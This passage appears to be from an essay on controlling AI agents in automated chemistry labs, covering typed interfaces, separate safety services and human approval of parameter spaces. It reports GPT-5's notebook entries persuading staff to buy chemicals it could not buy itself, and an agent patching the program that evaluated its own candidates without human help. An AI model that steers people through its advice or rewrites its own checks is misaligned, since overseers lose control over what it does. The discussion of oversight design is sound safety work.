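A typed interface can keep an action space closed even after a lab adds a general planner, because it accepts only requests of a declared form, such as four volumes that add up to 250 µL. Chen and colleagues suggest viewing a language model as a high-level controller that proposes actions, which separate tools then check and carry out. This is close to Drexler's translation program, which can contain a great deal of knowledge while its output stays within a fixed type.

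A system can get around such an interface through text that people read. GPT-5 could not buy chemicals, but its notebook entries persuaded Ginkgo's staff to buy some. Drexler warns that optimizing a system for the results of its advice also rewards it for getting people to accept that advice. The proposed remedy is to optimize for the results that would follow if people took the advice, so that the system is not rewarded for manipulating them.

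An agent can also get around safety limits by changing code. When a configuration error disrupted Óptima's purely computational search for laser molecules, the agent diagnosed the problem, patched the program that evaluated its candidates and resumed without human help. A system that can rewrite its evaluator could also change what counts as success, and a safety limit in the same program would not reliably constrain it. Möller and colleagues kept RoboChem-Flex's safety limits in a separate service on the robot's computer, outside the programs that the agent wrote.

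Tobias and Wahab want people to review and approve all experimental plans and code, with safeguards against later changes. They also want a supervisor who can stop a system that conceals or falsifies experimental details. Approving every experiment would be hard in a large campaign. Reviewing GPT-5's 29,527 recipes at one minute each would have taken 492 hours, or about 12 working weeks.

Approving a parameter space takes much less time. When the Liverpool group chose ten ingredients and their permitted amounts in 2020, it in effect approved more than 98 million mixtures at once. A space needs further review mainly when it changes. An eleventh ingredient would add ten pairs and 45 sets of three for a chemist to consider. In the laser search, Óptima used a fixed rule to enlarge its list of candidates from 360 to 2,592, and the operator kept control over such expansions. Those molecules existed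 only in a computer. With real reagents, each addition would need the same safety check as the original list.
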